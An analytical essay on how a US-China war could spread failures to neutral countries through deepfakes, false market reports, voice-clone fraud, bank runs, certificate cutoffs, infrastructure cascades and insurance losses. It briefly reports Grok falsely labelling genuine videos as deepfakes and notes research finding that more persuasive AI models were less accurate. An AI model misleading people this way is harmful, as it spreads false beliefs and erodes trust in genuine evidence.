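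In January 2019, soldiers in Gabon attempted a coup after the release of a video of President Ali Bongo, who had been out of public view for months. *Deepfakes and the 2020 US elections* (2021) relays an account in which the video triggered the coup because soldiers believed it was fake, although it was genuine. The plotters had other complaints, so the video probably influenced the timing of the coup more than it caused it.

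### Whether fakes change minds

Sceptics doubt that fabricated content persuades many people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research on the 2016 American election, which found that false stories mostly reached people who already agreed with them and had little measurable effect. Soubhik Barari, Christopher Lucas and Kevin Munger tested fake videos of political scandals on Americans. Nearly half of the viewers believed the scandal, but people who read or heard the same false story believed it about as often. On this evidence, better fake video would increase the amount of false content more than its power to persuade.

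Conversation seems to persuade people better than pictures. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on almost 77,000 people in Britain. Talking to a model changed opinions considerably more than reading a short text by one, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, reports that AI beat champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

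The sceptics mostly studied posts that people scroll past, so these results don't refute them. The volunteers in the experiments had agreed to talk, whereas a belligerent that wanted to turn a neutral public against sanctions would first have to get people into a conversation. That is easier now that many people ask chatbots about the news. During the 2026 war, Grok, the chatbot built into X, wrongly called videos of the Israeli prime minister deepfakes, which fed rumours about where he was.

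Lying to neutral countries in wartime long predates AI. Britain cut Germany's transatlantic telegraph cables in August 1914, so Americans got most of their war news through London. In 1917 British newspapers reported that Germany was boiling down soldiers' corpses for fat. The story was false, and the memory of it later made some people slower to believe reports of the Holocaust, an early example of the liar's dividend. A retired Pakistani officer told Global Voices (2025) that state-controlled media in India and Pakistan had promoted official accounts during the wars of 1965 and 1971.

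The cost, volume and reach of fakes have changed. Dale (2026) recalls in *Fake explosions, fake missiles, fake troops* that the fakes about Ukraine in 2022 were mostly crude edits and mislabelled clips. Now somebody with no training can have AI generate a new scene in minutes. Forgers can also imitate a particular person, which matters more for phone calls than for propaganda. Censorship has changed less. Iran shut down the internet, and commercial satellite companies limited their images of the Middle East, so outsiders had fewer genuine images to check fakes against.

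### False reports and prices

A lie that fools few people can still do damage if those people are trading. On the morning of 7 April 2025, American share prices were falling because of new tariffs. A television interviewer had asked Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, whether Trump would consider pausing them for 90 days. Hassett replied that Trump would decide.

Nearly two hours later, several accounts on X posted identical messages claiming that Hassett had said Trump was considering a pause for every country except China. The Donut's *A fake tariff headline sent US stocks on a $2+ trillion ride* (2025) gives the time as about 10:10. The claim was repeated by Walter Bloomberg, an account with more than 850,000 followers and no connection to Bloomberg News. At 10:14 presenters on the business channel CNBC were discussing the claim as unconfirmed, and at 10:18 the channel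 ran it as a banner. Reuters then published a headline citing CNBC.

The Dow Jones index went from 1,700 points down on the day to more than 800 points up, according to NewsNation's *Bogus report on tariff pause briefly lifted markets*. The Journal reports that the broader S&P 500 rose nearly 6 per cent from its level just before the headline. Between 10:08 and 10:18 the market's value swung by $2.4 trillion, according to Michigan Public (2025). Once the White House denied the report, the Dow fell back to a loss of 629 points. Anyone who bought near the top lost money, but the market as a whole had corrected itself within the hour.

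A false claim can move markets in wartime without AI or forgery. On 10 March 2026 the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, wrongly posted on X that the navy had escorted a tanker through the Strait of Hormuz. American crude had settled at about $95 a barrel the day before. It was at around $81 at 1:40 that afternoon, according to Argus Media's *Hormuz escort claim pushes oil futures lower* (2026). At its lowest it had fallen 19 per cent, to about $77, according to Roytburg's *The fog of war is coming from inside the White House* (2026). Wright's account deleted the post within minutes, and oil closed at $83.45.

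The post caused only part of the fall. InvestmentNews' *Oil rollercoaster as a proclamation and a deleted message fuel volatility* notes that oil prices were already dropping because Trump had called the war "very complete". The department blamed staff who had put the wrong caption on a video. Because the account was genuine, checking the sender's identity would not have caught the error.

### Voices, documents and bank runs

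In early 2024 an employee of Arup, a British engineering company, joined a video call in Hong Kong with people who looked and sounded like the finance chief and other colleagues. The others on the call were AI imitations, and the employee sent the fraudsters about $25 million. Sarah Barrington and colleagues found in 2025 that listeners thought a cloned voice and a real recording came from the same speaker about 80 per cent of the time. In late 2024 the US Treasury's financial-crime office warned banks that criminals were also using AI to make false identity documents.

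The remedy is to go back to slower checks, such as phoning the customer on a number the bank already holds, asking two employees to approve a payment, or insisting on a visit to a branch. If a bank receives 10,000 payment instructions a day and each call-back takes ten minutes, checking 1 per cent of them takes about 17 hours of staff time a day, or about two people. Checking 20 per cent takes 333 hours, or more than forty people.

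War would make fraudulent requests harder to spot because unusual requests would become common. In peacetime, an email saying that a supplier has changed its bank should alarm the accounts department. After sanctions or an attack on a payment system, hundreds of honest suppliers would send similar emails in the same week. Refugees, and foreigners whose consulate had closed, would have the most trouble proving who they were.

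False messages have started bank runs without AI. In June 2014 anonymous messages claimed that Bulgarian banks were in trouble, and customers of First Investment Bank withdrew about 800 million lev, more than $500 million, in one day. The government then arranged credit for the banks and the run ended. Bulgarians had reason to be nervous because another large bank had failed the week before.

A depositor who knows that a rumour is false may still withdraw, because other people's withdrawals could empty the bank. Jasmina Arifovic and Janet Hua Jiang tested this in a laboratory game by showing players random announcements about how many others would withdraw. Players ignored the announcements when it was fairly clear which choice was safe, but often followed them when it was unclear.

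In 2025 the British groups Say No to Disinfo and Fenimore Harper showed 500 bank customers AI-generated posts claiming that their money was not safe. About a third said they would be extremely likely to move it, and another 27 per cent said somewhat likely. These figures may overstate the risk, because people often don't do what they say they would in surveys, and both groups work on countering disinformation. The experiments and the Bulgarian case suggest that a forged message could bring down a bank that people already doubt, but probably not one that looks sound. In wartime, people might doubt many banks. Deposit insurance reduces the risk where a country has it and people trust the government to pay.

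### Forged messages between governments

A forgery can do the most harm when it only has to fool one person who commands an army. In November 2008, after gunmen from Pakistan attacked Mumbai, a caller who claimed to be India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president with war. Pakistan put its air force on alert, and India said the minister had made no such call. That caller used his own voice, but in 2025 somebody used AI to imitate the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, in messages to at least three foreign ministers.

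A frightened government has little time to check whether an image or message is real, and it may already expect the worst. Kempkey and colleagues argue that synthetic media erode the shared facts that crisis communication depends on. A government can also exploit the doubt, for example by ignoring a real ultimatum and later claiming that it looked forged.

Governments can protect themselves against forged messages with a shared secret key. The sender's machine uses the key and the message to compute a short code, and the receiver's machine repeats the calculation and checks that the codes match. They won't match if a forger changes even one word, and a forger who can copy a president's voice perfectly still can't produce a valid code without the key. The hotline that Washington and Moscow opened in 1963 carried typed text. Each side enciphered its messages with random keys delivered through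 its embassy, so a forger without the keys could have sent only gibberish.

Even if a hotline can prove who sent a message, the other side may not answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Most countries outside a war would have no such line to one or both belligerents. If each of the 193 members of the United Nations wanted a separate secret key with every other, they would need 193 × 192 ÷ 2 = 18,528 keys. Digital signatures avoid this because each government keeps one private key for signing and publishes a matching public key, which anybody can use to check the signature. But the others still need to be sure that the public key belongs to that government.

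### How a browser recognises a website

Websites have the same problem with billions of visitors, and they solve it with certificates. When somebody opens a bank's site, the site sends a certificate containing its web address, its public key, an expiry date and the signature of a certificate issuer. The browser checks the address and the date, then checks the issuer's signature with a public key that came with the browser or the operating system. Finally, the site signs fresh data to prove that it holds the matching private key and has not just copied somebody else's certificate.

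Before signing a certificate, most issuers confirm only that the applicant controls the web address, usually by asking them to place a random code there. A certificate for a bank's address therefore doesn't prove that the bank is honest or that a similar-looking address is safe.

Four American organisations, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, maintain the main lists of trusted certificate issuers. By some counts, one American non-profit issuer, Let's Encrypt, supplies certificates to more than half of the world's websites. Any issuer on the lists can normally issue a certificate for any web address, so one weak issuer endangers everybody. In 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer, and made a false certificate for Google. Somebody used the certificate to spy on about 300,000 people in Iran. Browser makers removed DigiNotar from their lists, and the Dutch government had to quickly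 replace the certificates on its own sites.

If issuers stopped serving a country, its sites would keep working until their certificates expired. Many sites renew when a third of a certificate's life is left, so at the cutoff their certificates would have between a third and all of their life remaining. Since March 2026 the longest permitted life has been 200 days, so sites using such certificates would fail between about 67 and 200 days after the cutoff. From 2029 the limit will be 47 days, and they would fail after about 16 to 47. The industry is shortening certificates mainly so that a stolen one becomes useless sooner, but this also leaves a country less time to find another issuer.

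### Russia after 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine, several foreign issuers stopped selling website certificates to Russian customers, and some revoked those of sanctioned banks. In March 2022 the Russian government offered certificates from its own national issuer. Chrome, Safari and Firefox did not accept these certificates, so visitors to sites using them saw a security warning unless they installed the Russian issuer's key or used a Russian browser such as Yandex's.

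Most Russian websites never needed certificates from Russia's state-run authority. *Where .ru?* (Jonker et al., 2022) found that Let's Encrypt, an American organisation, was soon issuing nearly all new certificates for Russian domains after the invasion of Ukraine. Its decision to keep serving Russian sites, except those of sanctioned bodies, kept the web from splitting in two. In a war with China, the US government might forbid it to issue certificates to Chinese sites.

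Customers of the affected Russian banks in Armenia or Kazakhstan had to put up with the warnings or trust the Russian key. Trusting it is risky because whoever controls an issuer can sign a false certificate for any address and, if they also control the network, read what people send. In 2019, Kazakhstan's government told citizens to install its own key, which made such interception possible, and the American browser makers blocked it.

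If the United States and China each stopped accepting the other's certificate issuers, a Malaysian bank might need two certificates, one for customers with American browsers and one for those with Chinese browsers. A large bank would manage, because a web server can hold both and choose which to send. A small exporter might get a certificate for only one side. Its other customers would see security warnings and learn to click past them, which would help fraudsters. AI has little part in this, except that it might help hackers find flaws in an issuer's software.

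### Labels that record where a picture came from

Cameras can sign pictures much as websites sign data. Under C2PA, the main standard, a camera computes a short fingerprint of the image and signs it, and editing software can add a signed record of each change. If anybody alters the picture without recording the change, the fingerprint no longer matches. AI companies can attach a label identifying an image as AI-generated, or hide a watermark in it. Google's watermark detector helped BBC Verify show that a satellite picture of heavy damage to an American base in Bahrain was fake.

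Labels are easily lost when people repost content. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) describes a clip that its maker correctly labelled as AI on YouTube, but that people then shared on TikTok without the label, as real footage from Iran. Alimardani, who works for the human-rights organisation WITNESS, told the Reuters Institute that origin labels played no part in what people saw of the Iran war, because most phones do not sign pictures and most platforms do not show the signatures.

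Wider use of signatures would help witnesses whose recordings are signed but make other witnesses' recordings easier to deny. If 72 of the 90 genuine recordings in the earlier example were signed, nobody could plausibly deny those 72. But *U* would fall to 18 while the 10 fakes remained, so the liar's dividend on the unsigned recordings would rise from 10 per cent to 10 ÷ 28, or 36 per cent. The people with unsigned recordings would often be those who have old phones or are afraid to attach a traceable signature to footage of soldiers.

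A valid signature also does not show that a picture is true. A camera will sign a photograph of a screen, and in 2025 Nikon revoked its certificates after a user got one of its cameras to sign an image the camera had not taken. The Israeli prime minister's official account posted a video of him addressing Iranians in Farsi, which he does not speak. Eurovision News Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* reports that the pictures were real but the voice was AI-generated. His office could still have signed the video legitimately, because it was the office's own post.

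## How a failure in one system causes failures in others

A bank can usually cope with a failed data centre, a false rumour or a telephone outage. It may not cope with all three on the same morning, because staff would normally deny the rumour through the bank's app and check suspicious payments by phone. A war between major powers could cause many such combinations of failures in countries that are not fighting. In peacetime, failures that spread from one system to another usually stop early. More often, one broken system slows the repair of another.

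### Why two linked networks break sooner than one

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) presents the best-known model of how failures spread between systems. Its example is a power grid whose stations need computers to control them, and a computer network that needs electricity from those stations. In the model, the nodes within each network are linked at random, and each node depends on one partner in the other network. A node works only while its partner works and it belongs to the largest connected cluster of its own network.

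Suppose an attack destroys some power stations. The computers that depended on them stop, which cuts other computers off from the main cluster. Those computers stop too, and so do the power stations they control. The failures spread back and forth between the two networks until every remaining node is connected in both.

Let *k* be the average number of links per node, *p* the share of nodes that survive the attack, and *S* the share still working at the end. Then

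one network: *S* = *p* × (1 − e^(−*kS*))

two networks: *S* = *p* × (1 − e^(−*kS*))²

The term in brackets is the chance that a node is connected to the working cluster. The second formula squares it because the node needs a connection in both networks.

If *x* stands for *kS*, the second formula can be rearranged as *pk* = *x* / (1 − e^(−*x*))². The right-hand side is never less than 2.4554, so nothing keeps working if *pk* is below that. (The paper's summary gives 2.445, but its equations give 2.4554.) The same step gives a threshold of 1 for a single network, which therefore breaks up when *p* falls below 1/*k*, while a linked pair breaks up when *p* falls below about 2.46/*k*. With four links per node, a single network breaks up after losing 75 per cent of its nodes, but a linked pair does so once the attack has removed about 39 per cent.

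| Nodes lost in the attack | Still working, one network | Still working, two linked networks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | 71% |
| 30% | 65% | 56% |
| 38% | 55% | 37% |
| 39% | 54% | 0% |
| 75% | 0% | 0% |

The pair of linked networks also fails with little warning. About 31 per cent of its nodes still work just before it collapses completely, whereas a single network shrinks gradually to nothing.

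### How real infrastructure differs

Real networks are not random, and most nodes have some backup. *Interdependent networks* (2010) found that if fewer nodes depend on a partner, the sudden collapse becomes a gradual decline. Geography can have the opposite effect. *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) studied networks laid out like a street grid and found that any amount of dependence made the collapse abrupt.

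Links between systems can also prevent failures. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (2011) found that some connection between two networks can make the largest failures rarer, though small ones become more common. Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, simulated Poland's power grid with a communication network attached. When a line fails in a real grid, its current moves to other lines and may overload some that are hundreds of miles away. Operators who can see the overload can cut demand before those lines fail too. More communication links made the grid safer in two of the three versions tested. They made it less safe in the third, where losing communications immediately shut down the local power equipment, a dependence that engineers try hard to avoid.

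Cascades in records of actual failures are also milder than the random-network model predicts. *Empirical findings on European critical infrastructure dependencies* (Luiijf, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2010) used a database of more than 4,500 serious disruptions reported in the news media worldwide. Among the European ones, it found hardly any cases of two systems bringing each other down. *The State and the Threat of Cascading Failure Across Critical Infrastructures* (van Eeten, Nieuwenhuijs and colleagues, 2011) found that failures often spread, but mostly in one direction from energy and telecommunications, and that most stopped quickly. These incidents happened in peacetime, when nobody was choosing targets or attacking the repair crews.

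Danziger and Barabási (2020), in *Recovery Coupling in Multilayer Networks*, argue that slow repair is the better-documented danger. They collected data on more than 5 million American power cuts from 2019. Repairs normally kept pace with failures, but in the worst storms they fell far behind. One explanation is that the power companies ran out of crews. Danziger and Barabási tested this on a storm that flooded roads around Houston in September 2019. After ten hours, crews had fixed more than 95 per cent of the faults over 30 kilometres from a flooded road, but 40 per cent of the faults within 5 kilometres of one were still unrepaired. A shortage of crews would have slowed repairs everywhere, so the flooded roads were probably the main cause of the delay, although the flooded districts may also have had worse damage.

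According to Danziger and Barabási, the communications failure during Italy's blackout of September 2003 made the blackout last longer because operators could not talk to each other. They say it did not bring down more of the grid, although researchers often describe the blackout as a chain reaction between the power grid and its communications.

### The main links

| Link | Delay | Buffer |
|---|---|---|
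| Satellite time to mobile networks | About 4 hours with quartz clocks, 2 days with rubidium | Backup clocks, time sent by cable |
| Mobile networks to card payments | Minutes | Cash, a second phone operator, offline cards |
| Cloud data centres to banks | Minutes | A copy in another region, branches, cash machines |
| War insurance to trade | None under the five-powers clause, three to seven days after a notice; weeks before shops run short | State insurance, goods in stock |
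| Chips to share prices | Seconds for shares, weeks for factories | Trading halts, chip stocks |
| Loss of trust to bank deposits | Hours | Deposit insurance, central-bank loans |

Failures have spread through several of these links in peacetime. In July 2022 a fault at Rogers, a Canadian phone company, stopped debit-card payments across the country for most of a day. In March 2023 customers of California's Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day after worrying news spread online.

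Share prices can fall long before any factory runs out of chips, because traders act on the shortage they expect. Insurance Journal puts the combined market value of TSMC's ten largest customers at $14 trillion, so even a threat to TSMC's factories could destroy a lot of wealth.

It is harder to judge how soon losing satellite time would cause other failures, partly because some estimates come from organisations that want people to buy or build backups. NIST, the American standards agency, warned in 2021 that critical systems often cannot work properly without accurate time. RNT Foundation's *The impact of a long lasting, widespread GPS outage* (2021) quotes NIST's view that the effect on mobile phones "would likely be staggering". The foundation, which campaigns for alternatives to GPS, takes "long lasting" to mean 24 hours. Adtran's *Oscilloquartz SilverTalk* (2026), a presentation by a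 company that sells clocks, gives a timeline in which the power grid's protection systems become unreliable within two hours, and rolling blackouts could follow within a day if there is no backup timing. This timeline is conjecture, and it fits poorly with the fact that most of a grid's safety switches do not use satellite time.

### One country's first month

This section uses an invented country of 20 million people in South-East Asia as an example. It makes clothes and car parts, imports all its oil and holds enough fuel for 30 days. Its largest bank runs on a cloud region in a neighbouring country. One morning, American and Chinese ships open fire on each other near Taiwan, and warships off the invented country's northern coast begin jamming satellite signals. We call each step that follows "observed" if something similar has happened before, "modelled" if it comes from a calculation,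 and "conjectured" otherwise.

In the first hour, share prices fall around the world, as they did in 1914. Investors move into dollars and the country's currency drops, as happened in March 2026. War cover ends for every ship heading to its ports, and some captains stop to wait for instructions, though this is conjecture because insurers have never had to apply the clause that ends cover. A fake video shows the main port on fire, as happened with Bahrain.

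By the afternoon, phone masts in the north that rely on quartz clocks are interfering with each other (modelled), and card terminals that connect through those masts stop working (observed in Canada after a different fault). Missiles then hit the neighbouring country's data centres, and the bank's app fails (observed in the Gulf). A forged message says the bank has run out of money. Customers cannot check their balances in the app, and the bank cannot phone those in the north, so thousands queue for cash (the combination is conjectured, but false messages alone have started bank runs).

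During the first week, ships wait offshore while their owners look for new insurance. This has been observed near Hormuz, although fear of attack also kept ships away there. The central bank lends a troubled bank money to pay its depositors. Some depositors exchange that money for dollars, which pushes the currency down further, as happened in Indonesia in 1997 and 1998. Engineers know how to fix the phone network, but they need better clocks, which are on a ship that has not sailed. This delay is conjecture, although storms have delayed repairs in a similar way.

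By the end of the month, fuel imports have been half their normal level. With normal consumption, the 30-day stock would have lasted 60 days. But hospitals, phone masts and data centres are running generators, which adds a tenth to consumption, so it will last

30 ÷ (0.5 + 0.1) = 50 days

A car-parts factory closes because its foreign customers have no chips, as happened on a smaller scale in 2021. The factory then stops repaying its loan to a bank that was already in trouble, though this step is conjecture.

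Nearly every step has a precedent, but the whole sequence does not. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues, about far worse disasters, that evidence for one step does not establish the whole path. If a banking collapse needed six steps and each had an independent 80 per cent chance, the chance of all six would be 0.8⁶, or about 26 per cent. The real chances are not independent, because one war would make all six steps more likely together, and the collapse could also happen by a shorter route.

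### Why separate losses cannot be added

The Bloomberg economists counted only the larger shock in each industry to avoid counting the same losses twice. Suppose a factory makes 100 cars a day. A chip shortage alone would cut output by 60, and a closed port alone would cut it by 50. Adding these gives a loss of 110 cars, which is more than the factory makes. If the same cars need both the missing chips and the port, the real loss could be as low as 60.

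Adding up losses estimated one channel at a time can also understate the total. A hospital with a generator can stay open during a power cut, and it can stay open during a fuel shortage while the mains supply works. Each failure causes no loss when estimated separately, but the two together close the hospital.

Multiplying a one-day loss by the length of a war would also exaggerate the total. The Fast Mode's *GNSS-independent time synchronization* reports estimates by the consultancy London Economics that losing satellite navigation would cost Britain about £1.4 billion in one day and £7.6 billion in a week. The weekly figure is lower than seven times the daily loss, £9.8 billion, presumably because people adapt or catch up on delayed work.

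*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), a paper on estimating AI risks, points out that adding the probabilities of two events gives the chance of at least one happening only if they cannot both happen. A war between major powers and a large attack on payment systems could both happen, and the war would make the attack much more likely.

### What insurers' scenarios assume

Some researchers model the whole war at once instead of adding up separate estimates. *Lloyd's geopolitical conflict scenario sees global economy exposed to $14.5tn loss* (2024) presents an estimate by the Lloyd's insurance market and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies. In the scenario, a superpower invades a major economy, a rival superpower opposes it, and sanctions and blocked shipping lanes force countries to rearrange their trade.

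*Counting the economic cost*, from Lloyd's, estimates that the world would lose $7.8 trillion over five years (1.2 per cent of output) if the war ends within a year, and $50 trillion (7.6 per cent) if it lasts three years and draws in many countries. Its main estimate, an average weighted by probability, is $14.5 trillion, or about 2.2 per cent. Bloomberg estimates that a Taiwan war would reduce output by 9.6 per cent in one year, which is equivalent to 1.9 per cent over five years. The two estimates are therefore close if the world recovers after the first year, and Bloomberg's is higher if it does not.

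Lloyd's also gives an expected loss of $1.4 trillion, which implies roughly a 10 per cent chance of such a war within five years. The researchers based their probabilities on the number of wars of each size since 1947. The closest to a war between superpowers was in Korea, where American and Chinese troops fought from 1950, so the count is weak evidence of how likely a superpower war is. Carpenter and colleagues use the term "Lucretius problem" for inferring future risks only from past ones.

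In this scenario, Lloyd's expects neutral countries to lose less because they may be able to trade with both sides, and some might profit for a while as alternative suppliers. That assumes the superpowers allow it. If Washington cut off banks that dealt with China, many neutral countries would have to give up part of that trade.

The harm spreads more widely in an older Cambridge scenario. *China-Japan Geopolitical Conflict Scenario* (Bowman, Caccioli and colleagues, 2014) describes nine months of air strikes between China and Japan, with their allies staying out and exports halved for a year. The world loses $17 trillion over five years, of which China and Japan bear about $6 trillion, so nearly two-thirds of the loss falls on countries that are not fighting. (The text prints "billion" for the two countries' loss, which cannot be right.) Insurers pay only $40 billion, or 0.2 per cent of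 the total, because most policies exclude war.

Lloyd's has separate scenarios for other disasters. It puts the cost of a cyberattack on a major payment system at $3.5 trillion over five years, and InsurTech Insights' *Lloyd's Highlights Extreme Space Weather Risks* reports up to $2.4 trillion for a solar storm. Adding the cyberattack losses to the war losses would count many of the same lost sales twice. For some disasters, such as a volcanic eruption, Lloyd's calculates each country's loss as though the disaster had struck there, so the country figures do not add up to the world total.

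### What interrupts the sequence

A backup helps only if it does not need the system that has failed. A data centre with three days of fuel for its generator may be unable to buy more if the banks are down and its supplier accepts only electronic payment. A government can look for these dependencies by asking what each backup needs, and then what that needs. Backup communication routes need the same check, because two phone companies may lease fibres in the same cable. Stocks of diesel and cash are probably the cheapest place to start because they are useful in so many emergencies.

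Several technologies could replace time signals from navigation satellites. NIST has suggested distributing time through the Iridium communication satellites and bringing back a ground-based radio system called eLoran. But CISA's *Report on Positioning, Navigation*, from the US infrastructure security agency, concludes that firms are unlikely to buy alternatives to GPS unless regulations require them or they clearly pay for themselves. A phone company that buys better clocks pays the whole cost, but much of the benefit goes to shops and banks that use its network, so governments have good reason to require backups or help pay for them.

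Offline payments would keep shops open through a telephone outage. The card's chip approves a small purchase, and the terminal stores the record until the connection returns. If the customer had no money, somebody has to bear the loss. Sweden's central bank set a target of July 2026 for shops to be able to take offline card payments for food, medicine and fuel. People can also improvise, as they did in Ireland when a dispute closed the main banks for about six months in 1970. They paid each other with cheques that no bank could clear, and shopkeepers and publicans judged whose cheques were good. They could do this because, unlike an online shop, they knew their customers.

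Emergency lending can stop a bank run from spreading. After Silicon Valley Bank failed, the US government protected all the bank's depositors, and the Federal Reserve offered other banks loans against their bonds at face value. A central bank can create its own currency to lend, but a foreign country whose banks owe dollars needs dollar reserves or a swap line with the Federal Reserve.

Countries at war sometimes agree to spare a system they share. In July 2022 the United Nations and Turkey brokered a deal that let grain ships leave Ukraine's Black Sea ports. Lloyd's says the corridor allowed its market to insure the cargoes, so one agreement restored both shipping and insurance. Nearly 33 million tonnes left before Russia withdrew a year later. Ukraine then drove Russian warships away from the western Black Sea and reopened the route without Russia's consent. Countries could easily make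 a similar promise not to attack cable-repair ships or civilian data centres, but it would be harder to keep if the enemy's army used the same data centres.

### Whether people would adapt fast enough

Optimistic forecasts have been more accurate. Most failures in the news reports stopped quickly, Germany managed without Russian gas, and most of the Gulf's oil was reaching buyers again within eight months. People facing a shortage look hard for alternatives, and a forecast made on the first day cannot include those they find later.

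In all those cases, though, a working system nearby had capacity to lend. When every country needs the same thing at once, that help disappears. In the spring of 2020, about 80 countries and customs territories restricted exports of medical goods such as masks, according to the World Trade Organization. Each restriction made sense to the government that imposed it, but together they left importers with fewer places to buy. In a war between the United States and China, the same could happen with chips, tankers, dollars and spare cloud capacity. The invented country above would need dollars for fuel, its banks and replacement equipment, and spending more on one would leave less for the others.

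The pessimists are therefore probably right about the first few weeks, when inventories are falling and nobody has built new routes. Adaptation should become more effective after that, except where replacement takes years, as it does for a chip factory. Rich countries would recover sooner because they can outbid others for the remaining supplies. Global figures could therefore show a good recovery while poorer importers were still short of fuel.

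### Whether AI speeds failure more than repair

Danziger and Barabási give a formula that helps here. If a share *d* of working parts fails each day and crews repair a share *r* of the broken ones, the share broken settles at

*f* = *d* / (*d* + *r*)

As an invented example, suppose 1 per cent of a country's working servers fail each day and staff repair 20 per cent of the broken ones. About 5 per cent are out of action at any time. If AI makes attacks five times as frequent and repair five times as fast, that share stays the same. If attacks become five times as frequent but repair only twice as fast, the share rises to about 11 per cent.

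In software, AI might help attackers and defenders about equally, since a program that finds flaws can also write fixes. But most repairs involve more than software. If engineers need two hours to find a fault and ten days to get a part, an AI that finds the fault instantly shortens the job by less than 1 per cent. AI cannot do much to speed up a cable ship or persuade a shipowner to send a crew into danger. It can help someone forge a message in minutes, while a bank may need months to win back the customers who believed it. AI would probably speed up failures more than repairs, at least early in a war, but there are no good wartime measurements of either.

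Repairs could also come to depend on AI. In Danziger and Barabási's model, two systems that need each other for repair can get stuck with both broken, even if crews would normally work fast. An engineer who relies on a cloud-based AI assistant to restore a network cannot reach the assistant while the network is down. A phone company can avoid this by keeping printed manuals, storing a smaller model on its own computers, and making its staff practise repairs without the cloud or the assistant.
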